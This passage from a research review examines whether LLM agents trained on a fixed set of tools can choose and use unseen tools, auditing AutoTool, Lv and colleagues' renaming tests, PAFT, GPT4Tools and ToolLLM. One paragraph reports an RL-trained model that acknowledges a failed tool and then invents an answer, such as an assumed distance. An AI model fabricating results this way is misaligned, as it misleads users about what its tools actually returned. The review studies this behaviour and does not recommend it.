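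The score was F1, which combines the share of the model's commands that were right with the share of the required commands that it produced. With no help, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.13. The best set of demonstrations raised this to 0.19, and documentation alone to 0.45. Adding demonstrations to the documentation lowered the score slightly, to between 0.42 and 0.44. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 0.05 with its best demonstrations and 0.37 with documentation.

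Hsieh and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the documentation for three image and video tools released too recently for the model to know them. When asked to replace a bench with a blue sofa, the model combined two of them, one that finds objects and one that traces their outlines, with an older image generator. Programmers had recently built much the same pipeline by hand. This part of the study gives examples but no success rate.

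An F1 of 0.45 is far from reliable, and the new command names kept some of the old meaning, since "make" is a synonym of "create". Still, demonstrations without documentation did little, so the gain came mostly from reading the documentation. Models have improved a lot since then, and agents now routinely receive tools they know only from descriptions. The ability that AutoTool relies on therefore exists before any training on a fixed toolset. This helps the argument, but if a pretrained model can already match needs to descriptions, fixed-toolset training only has to preserve that ability, rather than teach it, while improving the agent's reasoning and the format of its calls.

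Documentation has to be good for this to work. Hsieh and colleagues cut the manuals to different lengths and found that performance rose with length up to about 600 words and then declined. They attributed the decline to those models' difficulty with long texts. Many real tools come with much less documentation than that, and Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *PLAY2PROMPT* that it is often minimal or noisy. Their system tries a tool out, studies its inputs and outputs, rewrites the documentation and adds examples of use. This improved performance for both open and closed models without any labelled data. The agents in *OpaqueToolsBench* likewise improved poor documentation by observing the results of their tool calls.

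These results partly support the premise, since rewriting a description would not help a model that ignored descriptions. They also show how often the original description is inadequate. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) points out that documentation explains how to call a tool but rarely shows what it returns. An agent may need to know, for example, that one tool's output contains the identifier another tool requires. The paper's remedy is to have the model test the tools in a sandbox before it starts work and record what they return. In AutoTool's terms, no training can place a tool correctly if its description omits the relevant fact.

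AutoTool's tool vectors may not capture word order. An embedding layer by itself gives each token the same vector, whatever words surround it. Zou and colleagues call their tool vectors "contextualized", but their formula doesn't specify how to combine the vectors of many tokens into one. If the system simply averages them, a tool that "converts speech to text" gets the same vector as one that "converts text to speech". Zou and colleagues support their claim that the embedding space generalises by citing work on word embeddings from 2013 and 2015, which did not involve choosing tools.

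### Does training on 460 tools teach matching?

This premise carries the most weight, because it is the only one about the effect of the training toolset. Rearranging AutoTool's formula reveals a limit on what a fixed set can teach. The score of tool *k* is

−γ‖*e*′ − *e*ₖ‖² = −γ‖*e*′‖² + 2γ *e*′·*e*ₖ − γ‖*e*ₖ‖².

The term −γ‖*e*′‖² is the same for every tool, so it cancels out of the probabilities. The remaining terms depend on the predicted vector *e*′ only through its dot products with the tool vectors. Any part of *e*′ at right angles to all the differences between training tool vectors therefore has no effect on the choice among those tools. The differences among 460 vectors span at most 459 dimensions, while vectors in models of this size have thousands.

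For example, suppose there are two components. The first measures how much a tool has to do with travel, and the second is positive for rail and negative for air. The training tools are `search_tickets` at (1, 0), `web_search` at (0, 0) and `get_weather` at (−1, 0). For the Lisbon flight, the model predicts (1, *b*). With γ = 1, `search_tickets` gets a probability of 72% whatever the value of *b*, so you can't tell from the choices in training whether *b* is right.

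The ticket company then replaces `search_tickets` with a train tool at (1, 1) and a flight tool at (1, −1). The odds of choosing the train tool over the flight tool are e⁴ᵇ. An agent with *b* = −0.5 picks the flight tool about seven times as often as the train tool, and an agent with *b* = 0.5 does the reverse, although both had identical scores in training. Training on a fixed toolset is therefore consistent with more than one selection rule, even in a system designed to match vectors.

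A defender of AutoTool can reasonably reply that pretraining may well push *b* in the right direction. The agent predicts *e*′ just after writing a rationale, and an agent that has written "I need air fares" already has the distinction between air and rail in its context. A set of 460 tools also covers many more distinctions than three travel tools do. The algebra shows only that the training choices can't guarantee the right result. Experiments are needed to measure how often an agent gets it right.

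One small independent experiment comes from *SCRIBE* (2025), which describes a method for training models to answer students' questions with tools. After training, the researchers added a web search tool that the model had not used in training, and had GPT-4o generate 27 questions designed to require it. The model called the tool on 9 of them. The researchers take this as evidence of generalisation. It does show that the model could sometimes choose a new tool, but the model did not call it on two thirds of the questions designed for it.

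On the 192 original questions, the model used web search 7 times before this training and 25 times after it. Most of those questions did not need the new tool, and adding it slightly reduced the quality of the answers. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a greater tendency to call tools of any kind, with little improvement in choosing among them.

Repetition could also make a model favour familiar tools. AutoTool's data contain 200,000 examples for 460 tools, an average of more than 400 per tool. When Blankenstein and colleagues continued Qwen3-8B's pretraining on text about a single tool, that tool's share of the choices in its group rose from 0.6% to 12.2% within the first third of the training and ended at 12.8%. Exposure alone therefore created a preference quickly, but the model still chose other tools most of the time. AutoTool's training, by contrast, rewards correct choices,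 which should limit preferences that cause errors among the 460 tools. But it can't penalise a preference for an old tool over a better new one, because no new tools appear during training.

### The results

Zou and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3-8B, which handles text, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also handles images. The table gives Qwen3-8B's percentage scores from the preprint. AIME is a mathematics contest for school students, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. HotpotQA, 2Wiki and Bamboogle require the agent to combine several facts, which it usually finds by searching. The three "V" tests present chart, mathematics and programming problems as images.

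| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | SFT and GRPO | AutoTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| AIME25 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 58.1 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 73.7 |
| HotpotQA | 26.2 | 34.3 | 38.6 | 45.1 |
| 2Wiki | 31.1 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 48.8 |
| Bamboogle | 37.4 | 40.2 | 52.8 | 56.8 |
| V-Chart | 6.0 | 16.3 | 22.8 | 24.7 |
| V-Math | 39.4 | 44.6 | 51.8 | 53.0 |
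| V-Code | 43.2 | 48.6 | 55.2 | 56.1 |

AutoTool beats SFT plus GRPO on all nine tests for the first model and all ten for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with average gains of 3.8 and 4.6 points. The conference version adds a comparison with ARPO, another reinforcement-learning method for agents, which ties with AutoTool on AIME24. The strongest part of these results is their consistency across the 19 comparisons with SFT plus GRPO, which suggests that extra training aimed at selection steps is useful. However, some of the gain could come simply from more training, since the second phase starts where GRPO stops.

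Zou and colleagues also compare AutoTool with agents that specialise in one kind of tool. In the preprint, ReTool, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to use code for mathematics, scores 70.1% on AIME24 but 21.4% on HotpotQA. Search-R1, trained on a search engine, scores 43.3% on HotpotQA but 12.1% on AIME24. AutoTool with Qwen3-8B does well on both kinds of task, scoring 68.8% on AIME24 and 45.1% on HotpotQA. This is evidence that training on a broad range of tools helps, but not that a fixed set is enough, because all three agents trained on fixed sets and AutoTool's was by far the broadest.

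In a further test, the researchers told the agent which tool to use before each call. This should have raised its scores considerably if AutoTool often chose badly, but HotpotQA rose only from 33.2% to 35.2%, 2Wiki from 36.5% to 38.1%, and MMSearch, a test of search with images, from 49.3% to 49.8%. AIME24 stayed at 46.7%, and V-Math fell slightly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B with AutoTool therefore loses little on these tasks through poor tool selection, though the choices may have been fairly easy. A mathematics problem usually needs code, a question about obscure facts needs search, and a text-only model given an image must extract the text first.

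### Auditing the evidence

None of these scores separately measures how well the agent uses unseen tools. At test time the agent chooses from 1,346 tools, including the 460 it trained on. The tools also come from three broad categories (code, search and images), so an unseen search tool may do the same job as a seen one. An agent that ignored all 886 new tools could still do well on every benchmark in the table if the old tools were enough for the tasks.

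Evidence that the agent sometimes calls new tools would not settle the question either. Of the 1,346 tools, 886 are new, so an agent choosing at random would pick a new one 65.8% of the time. A high rate of use is evidence of skill only if the choices are also good. Zou and colleagues count tool use only in runs that reached a correct answer, so their counts exclude runs in which an unfamiliar tool led to a wrong one.

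AIME24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and AutoTool's lead over GRPO with Qwen3-8B is two problems. A score of 20 out of 30 has a standard error of about 8.6 points. The preprint gives AutoTool's AIME24 score as 68.8% in the comparison with other agents and 66.7% in the comparison with other training methods. In the conference version, AutoTool ties with ReTool at 66.7%. V-Math draws some of its problems from AIME24, so the two scores are not fully independent.

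The average gains that Zou and colleagues report in their abstract are harder to reconcile with the preprint's results. They report 7.7% for writing code, 6.9% for multimodal tasks, 6.4% for mathematics and science, and 4.5% for search. The last two figures match the average gains over GRPO across both models, in percentage points, but the same calculation gives 1.9 points for V-Code and 2.3 points for the other image-based tests.

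A discrepancy in how the data is described matters more for the argument. In the main text, Zou and colleagues describe a data set with selection rationales across more than 1,000 tools. In the appendix, they write that all the rationales and example solutions use only the 460 training tools, and that every training example has the same 460 candidates. If the main text were right, many of the "unseen" tools would have appeared in training. The appendix is more detailed, and in it they explain that they deliberately kept the other 886 tools out, so it is probably accurate. If so, AutoTool trained under the stricter kind of fixed toolset, with an identical candidate list every time, and any success on new tools would be more notable.

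The researchers did not train any version of AutoTool with a changing toolset, so they cannot show that fixed training works as well as varied training. A developer deciding how to train an agent would want to know whether it does, but the researchers claim only that a changing toolset is "not required". To show that, they need only one agent that trained on a fixed set and then chose well among new tools.

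For the weaker claim, AutoTool offers a plausible mechanism and a sensible separation of seen from unseen tools. Pretrained models can also work from documentation, which makes success more likely. But the evidence lacks a score on tasks that the 460 seen tools can't solve and an unseen one can.

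## Evidence that models memorise tool names and call sequences

In the AutoTool experiments, the agent always had access to the tools it had trained on. Lv and colleagues came closer to removing them in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (ICML 2026). They trained a small model on a fixed toolset, once by SFT and once by RL, and then renamed, redefined and rearranged the tools.

### Twelve tools and a database of places

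The sandbox holds a database of places in Beijing, with a name, telephone number, district, category and coordinates for each. The researchers replaced the names with random strings and the telephone numbers with invented ones, so the model couldn't answer from memory. Training and test tasks use different places.

Twelve tools look up these facts or calculate with them. One tool returns the coordinates for a name, another the telephone number for a set of coordinates, and a third the name for a telephone number, but no tool does any of these lookups in reverse. To find the telephone number of a place called `jzqkxdvp`, the agent must call `search_map_coordinates` and then `find_contact_at_coords`. Other tools measure the distance between two points or return a discounted ticket price. A task takes one to six calls. All training and test examples use the same prompt template, which contains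 the tool list, so this is the stricter kind of fixed toolset, where every example has the same candidate tools.

Both versions started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, and trained on 6,050 tasks. The SFT version trained for 800 steps. The RL version trained with GRPO for 280 steps, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for correct format. On 880 test tasks with unchanged tools, the original model scored 29.3%, the SFT model 82.3% and the RL model 91.4%.

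Besides accuracy, Lv and colleagues measured the share of invalid calls, the average number of calls per task, and how often a model declined a task it could not solve. They also computed an adaptation score, e^−(*n*−1), where *n* is the number of times the model tries a tool that no longer works. The score is 1 if the model moves on after one failure and 0.37 if it tries the tool twice.

### New names, and an old name with a new description

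The researchers altered three tools, one at a time: the distance calculator, the coordinate lookup and the adult ticket price tool. They renamed each tool in three ways. For the price tool, `get_adult_cost_by_name`, the new names were `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` (a small insertion), `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` (a synonym) and `Tool_r6t7` (a random identifier). In a fourth test, they kept the tool's familiar name but changed its description to exclude the old use. For example, the price tool now covered only service fees, and a second tool with the synonym as its name returned ticket prices.

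The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

| Change | Tool | Original model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Small insertion | Distance | 28.3 | 81.7 | 91.1 |
| | Coordinates | 30.3 | 81.6 | 89.8 |
| | Adult price | 29.2 | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Synonym | Distance | 27.6 | 81.6 | 91.4 |
| | Coordinates | 24.1 | 75.5 | 91.7 |
| | Adult price | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
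| Random identifier | Distance | 22.5 | 60.2 | 87.8 |
| | Coordinates | 23.2 | 68.4 | 91.0 |
| | Adult price | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Familiar name, use forbidden | Distance | 22.8 | 51.6 | 68.2 |
| | Coordinates | 19.1 | 57.0 | 73.5 |
| | Adult price | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |

These scores cover all 880 tasks, including many that don't need the altered tool, so they probably understate how often the models fail on tasks that do.

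Renaming hardly affects the RL model, except when the price tool has a random identifier. The SFT model loses 14 to 22 points with random identifiers. It also loses 15 points when a "1" is added to the price tool's name, about as much as with a random identifier, but less than 4 with the synonym. A near-copy of a memorised name may lead the model to complete the old one. In one logged failure, the SFT model called `search_map_coordinates` after the researchers had inserted "for" into that name. It got an error and then gave the distance calculator coordinates that no tool had returned. On average, though, the SFT model lost less than one point from this insertion, so near-copies aren't always harmful.

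Every model does worse when a familiar tool name is forbidden. The clearest sign of memorisation in this test is how often a model still calls the old tool. The original model seldom does, but SFT made such calls much more common. For the price tool, they make up 1.6% of the original model's calls, 4.8% of the RL model's and 23.4% of the SFT model's. For the distance calculator, the figures are 7.9%, 6.4% and 22.0%.

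Some of these errors occur even though the model has picked up information from the description. The distance calculator is now described as returning a constant for testing connections. In one failure, the model wrote that it would use "the fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai", called the tool, and gave the result, 300.0, as its answer to a question about two other places. This resembles Chen's finding that a model can locate the right description and still call the wrong tool.

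### A new rule, a shortcut and a reversed order

Three further tests change what the tools do. In the first, the ticket tools return a discounted price, and the model has to work out the original one. During training, the adult price was half the original and the child price a fifth. The test descriptions give a tenth for both. Changing the adult rule reduces the SFT model's accuracy to 68.9%, and changing the child rule reduces it to 76.5%. The RL model scores over 92% in both cases, with no loss. In one example, a tool returned 18.8 and the SFT model wrote that the discount factor was 0.1, but it answered 94, the result of dividing by the old child factor, instead of 188. The SFT model's memory of training therefore also interferes with how it uses a description after choosing the tool.

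The next test adds a shortcut, such as `get_tel_by_name`, which does in one call what previously took two. The SFT model rarely uses the three shortcuts tested, which receive only 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.1% of its calls. It keeps using the old sequences, which still work, and its accuracy stays between 80% and 82%, so an accuracy score alone would not show that it fails to adopt a better tool. The RL model gives the shortcuts 4.3%, 6.5% and 14.5% of its calls, and the original model gives them 6.1%, 27.7% and 11.7%.

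The last test reverses the order in which the tools depend on each other. The tools now turn a name into a telephone number, a number into coordinates, and coordinates into a name. Finding a number from a name takes one call instead of two, and finding coordinates from a name takes two instead of one. The RL model's accuracy falls from 91.4% to 43.6%, and the SFT model's from 82.3% to 39.7%. After 200, 400 and 600 training steps, the SFT model scores 16.9%, 13.4% and 15.1%, below the original model's 20.2%. This is the only test of altered tools in which a trained model scores below the original.

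Lv and colleagues report that both models often acted as if the old dependencies still held, although the documentation stated the new ones. Every successful training attempt had followed the old order, so neither model had a reason to check it. The reversal also renames tools, which could account for some of the loss. In another test, the researchers moved all twelve tools to a medical setting, with new names and descriptions, but kept the order of dependencies. The RL model scored 87.8% and the SFT model 59.2%. Since the RL model coped with twelve new names, the reversed order probably caused its collapse.

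### Why reinforcement learning held up better

Lv and colleagues argue that RL penalises wrong calls and so forces the model to use the tool descriptions, while SFT encourages it to rely on surface patterns. But names and descriptions always matched during training, so the reward alone can't explain why the RL model uses descriptions.

A simpler explanation is that RL preserved more of the original model's behaviour, because it builds on the model's own attempts, while SFT used demonstrations worded by another language model. The counts of calls to forbidden tools fit this explanation, because the RL model's count stays close to the original model's and the SFT model's doesn't. The researchers also used a learning rate 30 times higher for SFT and ran it for more steps, so some of the gap may reflect how far each method moved the model's weights. The experiment can't separate these causes.

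RL also exposed the model to failed calls, which the SFT demonstrations left out. This helps explain why the RL model does better on a test in which a tool returns an error that names its replacement. The RL model's accuracy is between 88.5% and 90.0%, depending on the tool, and its adaptation score is close to 1. The SFT model's accuracy is between 48.9% and 65.1%, with adaptation scores of 0.12 to 0.32. The RL model's advantage is much smaller when the tool returns nothing. Its accuracy drops to between 50.0% and 69.2%, compared with 45.8% to 62.2% for the SFT model.

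The SFT and RL models both do badly when a necessary tool fails and has no replacement. The original model declines to answer in 12.2% of these cases and the SFT model in 0.2%. The RL model often acknowledges the failure and then invents an answer. In one case it assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise". Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward that treats every problem as solvable.

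Their comparison follows earlier work outside tool use. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two methods on a visual navigation task and a reasoning task called GeneralPoints. Models trained with RL could handle changed rules and images, while those trained with SFT appeared to memorise the training rules. The researchers still needed SFT before RL to stabilise the format of the model's output.

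Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, dispute that imitation is the cause. They attribute much of SFT's apparent failure to training on fixed instruction templates. When they varied the prompts, SFT generalised well to unseen instructions, and when they also added written-out reasoning, it matched or beat RL on their benchmarks. Lv and colleagues trained on one fixed template, so their results can't show whether imitation or the lack of variety was responsible.

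### Perturbation-augmented fine-tuning

Lv and colleagues' own remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning (PAFT), keeps SFT and changes the data. By default, 30% of the training data consists of altered demonstrations, of three kinds:

- A tool returns an unexpected message partway through a task, such as a redirection to another tool, and the demonstration continues with the right recovery.
- A necessary tool fails with no alternative, and the demonstration ends with a refusal.
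- A second model rewrites tool names and documentation with synonyms and small disturbances.

The table compares models after 800 steps. The first three result columns give the percentage change in accuracy relative to the test with unchanged tools, and the last gives the refusal rate.

| Training data | Familiar name, use forbidden | Tool redirection | Reasoning test | Refusals after a fatal error |
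|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| With altered feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| With refusals | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| With altered names and documentation | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each kind of alteration mainly repairs the weakness it imitates. Changing the names and documentation reduces the loss on the forbidden-name test the most, but altering the feedback also cuts it from 50.4% to 30.1% without changing any names. Some of the original loss may therefore come from models carrying on after a bad result, as well as from choosing tools by name. The 30% share works slightly better than 20% or 40%. At 20%, for instance, the refusal rate is 90.4%.

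Some labels in the paper do not match its detailed results. Lv and colleagues describe the reasoning test as the one with reversed dependencies, but the figures for the original and SFT models match those for the move to a medical setting. With reversed dependencies, the SFT model lost 51.8% of its accuracy, not 28.0%. The paper therefore gives no clear evidence that PAFT repairs the most serious failure it reports. The forbidden-name column matches the results for the adult price tool alone, where SFT did worst. The SFT figures for redirection match none of the detailed tables.

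PAFT's training data also resemble its tests. Redirections and fatal errors appear in both, so the 99.6% refusal rate shows that the model learned to refuse in situations like those it had practised. Lv and colleagues say they generated the altered data without knowing the test set's specific variations. That guards against copying particular names, but the results are still weak evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of disturbance.

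### How much of the loss comes from training?

The original model also loses accuracy when the tools change, although it never trained on them. With random identifiers, it keeps 74% to 79% of its accuracy on the unchanged tools, while the SFT model keeps 73% to 83%, so by this measure SFT did not make the model more dependent on names. When a familiar name is forbidden, the original model keeps 65% to 78% and the SFT model 50% to 69%, so SFT appears to have done harm in this case. Even so, the final SFT model is more accurate than the original on every altered toolset in these tests. A developer would still pick the SFT model unless refusals mattered more.

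Lv and colleagues also conclude that robustness declines as training continues, but their SFT results mostly show the opposite. On the adult price tool with a forbidden name, the SFT model's accuracy loss shrinks from 67.7% at 200 steps to 53.9% at 400, 51.3% at 600 and 50.4% at 800. In four of six cases across the random-identifier and forbidden-name tests, the model keeps a larger share of its accuracy at 800 steps than at 200.

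The claim fits RL better. In the forbidden-name tests, the RL model keeps between 82% and 93% of its accuracy after 40 steps of training, but only between 70% and 80% after 280. Its accuracy in these tests still rises, from 44.2% to 64.3% for the price tool. The share it keeps falls because its accuracy with unchanged tools rises faster.

Early SFT results may be misleading in general. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance outside the training domain first fell and then recovered as training went on, so short runs underestimated generalisation. They studied long written reasoning, not tool calls, but the results of Lv and colleagues' SFT model with reversed dependencies similarly fell to 13.4% at 400 steps and then rose to 39.7% at 800. Only the last checkpoint shows that recovery.

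The sandbox is narrow, with one small model, twelve tools and simple questions about places. The researchers tested whether the results depended on synthetic tools by replacing the distance calculator with a real driving-distance service and retraining both models. The main patterns persisted. But none of the tests reorders the tool list, so they can't detect a model that chooses by position.

### Names in larger and newer models

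In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested renaming on a much wider range of tools. They took about 1,000 requests from two public benchmarks and gave the right tool a name that shared no content words with the old one. For example, `currency_conversion.get_rate` became `fx_historical_lookup` but kept the same accurate description. The rate at which models called a wrong or non-existent tool rose from 22.7% to 50.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.4% to 47.5% for Qwen-3.5-9B. Four stronger recent models made fewer errors, but their error rates also rose, from between 3.9% and 8.6% to between 19.6% and 31.4%.

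Some of the new names are also less informative than the old ones, as when `send_email` becomes `msg_dispatch`, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole effect. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they removed the tool list and asked six models for a tool call ten times per request. The name a model chose most often made up 61% to 78% of its answers on average, depending on the model. Models thus expect certain names before they see any tools. Errors stayed low when the right tool had the expected name, but when it had another name and a reworded description, errors rose with the strength of the model's expectation.

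Qi and colleagues also provide evidence, missing from Lv and colleagues' study, that training on standard names can make a model worse with new ones. They applied three existing training methods to both small models, and all three reduced errors with the standard names but increased them with the new names. One method, Gorilla, cut Llama's error rate from 22.7% to 13.2% with standard names but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% with new ones. The training also strengthened the models' expectations about names.

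The models could have used the tool descriptions. Qi and colleagues built a detector that checks a model's internal state for signs of conflict between the tool it expects and the current tool list. When the detector found a conflict, they increased the model's attention to the names and descriptions on the list. This reduced Llama's error rate with new names to 8.6% without changing its weights.

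Names can also carry useful information that a model hasn't memorised. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) improves small models' performance by giving tools names that suit what the models learned in pretraining, such as `ascii_converter` for a tool called Figlet. Human judges, who didn't know which names were new, preferred the new names in over half of their responses and the originals in about 10%. Some of the apparent bias towards familiar names therefore comes from those names being clearer.

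The effect of removing a tool's name depends on how clearly its description explains the tool. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced all function and argument names with labels such as `func_12`. Performance fell by about 3% on a set of tools with detailed descriptions, and to nearly zero on two sets of generic tools whose descriptions were harder to interpret. Lv and colleagues' sandbox is a fairly easy test of choosing tools without names, because its twelve tools have short, distinct descriptions.

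Evidence from models' internal states also suggests that they can attach a new name to a function. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* shuffled readable names among tools, then steered models towards particular tools by changing their internal states. In five of seven models, steering produced the name that the current list gave the function instead of the name a reader would expect.

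### Position and wording

Names seem to matter much less when several tools can do the job. Li and colleagues compared common and less common tool names in five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 6 of 29 estimates of a name's effect were distinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues offered no wrong tools and compared two meaningful names, so their result doesn't contradict that of Qi and colleagues. A model's preference for a name can be too weak to affect its choice between suitable tools, while a strong expectation about one name still causes errors.

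Models often chose between equivalent tools by their position. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in at least 92% of trials. Blankenstein and colleagues measured this position bias as the share of choices that would have to change for every position to be chosen equally often. It ranged from 17% for the largest Qwen3 model to 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

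A real difference between tools can overcome this bias. When a request required copying a second person on an email, all five models that Li and colleagues tested chose the only tool that could do so, even when it came second. But when that tool also called its recipient field `recipient_id` instead of `to`, three models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. The new field name suggests an account number, so the models may have treated the tool as unable to accept an email address. That inference would rest on the tool's current interface rather than a remembered name, but it can still lead to the wrong choice.

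Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted misleading tools among real ones and gave eight models 120 tasks. One kind of decoy had a plausible name but a description that revealed it returned old data. Six commercial models called such a decoy in about 2% of the tasks that included one, compared with 14% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12% for Qwen3-8B. This suggests that stronger models make better use of descriptions. However, the real tool kept its ordinary name, so a model that chose tools by familiar names would also have avoided the decoy.

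The commercial models were more vulnerable to boastful descriptions. They called tools with inflated claims, such as "research-grade", in about 22% of the tasks that included such tools. GPT-4.1, for instance, used `advanced_convert_units` to turn five miles into kilometres when an ordinary converter was available. Choosing by description protects an agent from outdated names, but it also lets whoever writes the descriptions influence the choice.

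## What counts as an unseen tool

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, most of the altered tools still did a familiar job under a new name. A deployed agent can encounter far less familiar tools, including whole applications it has never used and functions that no training tool performed. Researchers call all of these "unseen", so two studies that report success on unseen tools may have tested quite different abilities.

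### Five degrees of novelty

A function class is a group of tools that do the same job in different applications, such as product search in a shop and song search in a music service. We can use function classes to rank roughly how new a tool is to a model. The examples below are for a travel agent trained on `search_tickets`, `get_weather` and `web_search`.

| Degree | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
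| New name | Only the label | `search_tickets` becomes `tool_2c9` |
| New tool in a known function class | A tool with its own inputs and description, in a familiar application | The ticket company adds `search_ferries` |
| New application | A service with its own tools, records and rules, whose functions occur elsewhere in training | A restaurant guide with a search tool |
| New function class | A job that no training tool did | A tool that pays for the ticket |
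| New combination | The way tools depend on each other | A fare search that needs a route number from another tool |

A new combination is a property of the task, so every tool in it may be familiar. It comes last because the agent has to read each tool's description and also work out which tool's output another tool needs as input. It can occur together with any of the other kinds of novelty.

The middle of the scale depends on how finely researchers divide functions. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 463 tools from nine everyday applications into 14 function classes, an average of 33 per class. One class covers all searching, filtering and listing, so finding a song and listing emails count as the same job. If the classes were narrower, some tools that now belong to a known class would belong to a new one. Three people checked all 463 labels and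 agreed on about 89% of them, so others could probably reproduce the classes.

Another approach is to measure novelty as a distance. *Tools as Continuous Flow for Evolving Agentic Reasoning* (2026) represents tools as points in a space of meanings and proves an upper limit on the average error with unseen tools:

error on unseen tools ≤ error on the nearest training tools + *C*(δ + ε).

Here δ is the distance from the unseen tools to the region the training tools occupy, ε measures how sparsely the training tools cover that region, and *C* is a constant. If the error on the nearest training tools is 10%, *C* is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the error on unseen tools is at most 25%. The proof assumes that error changes gradually with distance, which may not hold for tools. For example, a rail search and a flight search have very similar descriptions, but an agent that confuses them fails completely.

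Similarity seems to affect which tools models choose. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) divides tools into three groups by similarity. A model trained only on correct sequences of calls favoured the high-similarity group even when the task didn't require it. Letting the model try tools during training helped most on problems with unfamiliar tools.

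### New to the training stage or new to the model

Researchers who hold out a tool exclude it only from their own stage of training. By then, the model has usually been pretrained on a large part of the web, and its developer has often trained it to use tools. Fang and colleagues, for instance, hold out the tools of Amazon and Gmail, but any recent language model has been trained on a great deal of text about both services. They suggest that some commercial models do well on their benchmark because those models' training data already covered similar applications.

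*Lomekwi* (2026), which studies whether agents discover tools for themselves, similarly criticizes older benchmarks for mixing discovery with recall, especially in domains that models have often seen. Renaming the tools, as Hsieh and colleagues did with Google's cloud commands, prevents only some of this recall, because the model has still learned what cloud software does.

A benchmark can also label tools as familiar when a model has never seen them. ToolBench, the data set from the ToolLLM project, has a test group of new instructions for familiar tools. But the model in *LAM SIMULATOR* (2025) trained on a small number of other tasks and tools, and had almost certainly never encountered the tools in that group. Whether a tool counts as unseen therefore depends on the particular model's training set.

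To measure what training on a fixed set of tools teaches, a study can reasonably test the model on tools that were absent from that training, even if the model may have seen them earlier. A good score alone doesn't show that the training helped, because the model might have done equally well before it, so the study also needs the original model's score on the same tools.

### GPT4Tools and ToolLLM

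Two projects from 2023 set the pattern for testing on held-out tools. In *GPT4Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) trained three open models, each with 13 billion parameters, to operate image software. The training data covered 23 tools, and a separate test required eight new ones. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model named the right tool, and the percentage in which its whole response was right, including the arguments and the decision to use a tool.

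| Model | Right tool, 23 familiar | Right tool, 8 new | All correct, 23 familiar | All correct, 8 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 97.6 | 97.0 | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 74.9 | 72.2 | 66.4 | 69.9 |
| OPT-13B | 98.3 | 89.6 | 93.2 | 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5, without this training | 96.1 | 99.5 | 84.8 | 91.5 |

Vicuna's small drop on the eight new tools probably overstates how well its training transferred. GPT-3.5, which wasn't trained on either group of tools, did better on the new ones, so the test with new tools was probably easier. It had only single requests, while the test with familiar tools also included longer conversations. Vicuna scored 9.3 points above GPT-3.5 on familiar tools but 0.9 points below it on new ones.

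Some of the eight new tools were also similar to tools used in training. Training included "Detect the Given Object" and "Segment the Given Object", and the new tools included "Detect Face" and "Crop the Given Object". Others, such as a tool that scores image quality, were less like the training tools. The test's average therefore combines results for tools with at least two degrees of novelty.

OPT and Vicuna had the same training data and scored almost the same on familiar tools, but OPT scored 12 points lower on new ones. The choice of model to train evidently affects performance on new tools, and scores on familiar tools don't reveal the difference.

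*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) separates three levels: new instructions for training tools, new tools in a familiar category, and new tools in a new category. Its "tools" are services from an online marketplace, and each can contain several functions, so the second level is closer to what this report calls a new application. The third level doesn't necessarily involve a new function class, because the categories are subjects such as sports, finance and weather, and looking up a match result is much the same job as looking up a share price.

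ToolLLaMA is a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 126,000 solutions. The table gives the percentage of single-service tasks that each model completed within a limited budget. All three models used the same search procedure, which lets a model abandon an unpromising sequence of calls and try another.

| Model | New instructions | New tools | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 57.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 |
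| ChatGPT | 54.5 | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4 | 60.0 | 71.5 | 67.0 |

ToolLLaMA scores higher the less familiar the tools are, but ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were not fine-tuned on ToolBench, also score higher on both groups of new tools. The groups therefore differ in difficulty, which hides any drop in score caused by novelty. More seriously, Qin and colleagues gave each model the correct functions for the task. The scores show that ToolLLaMA could use new services from their documentation, but they give little evidence of whether it could choose them.

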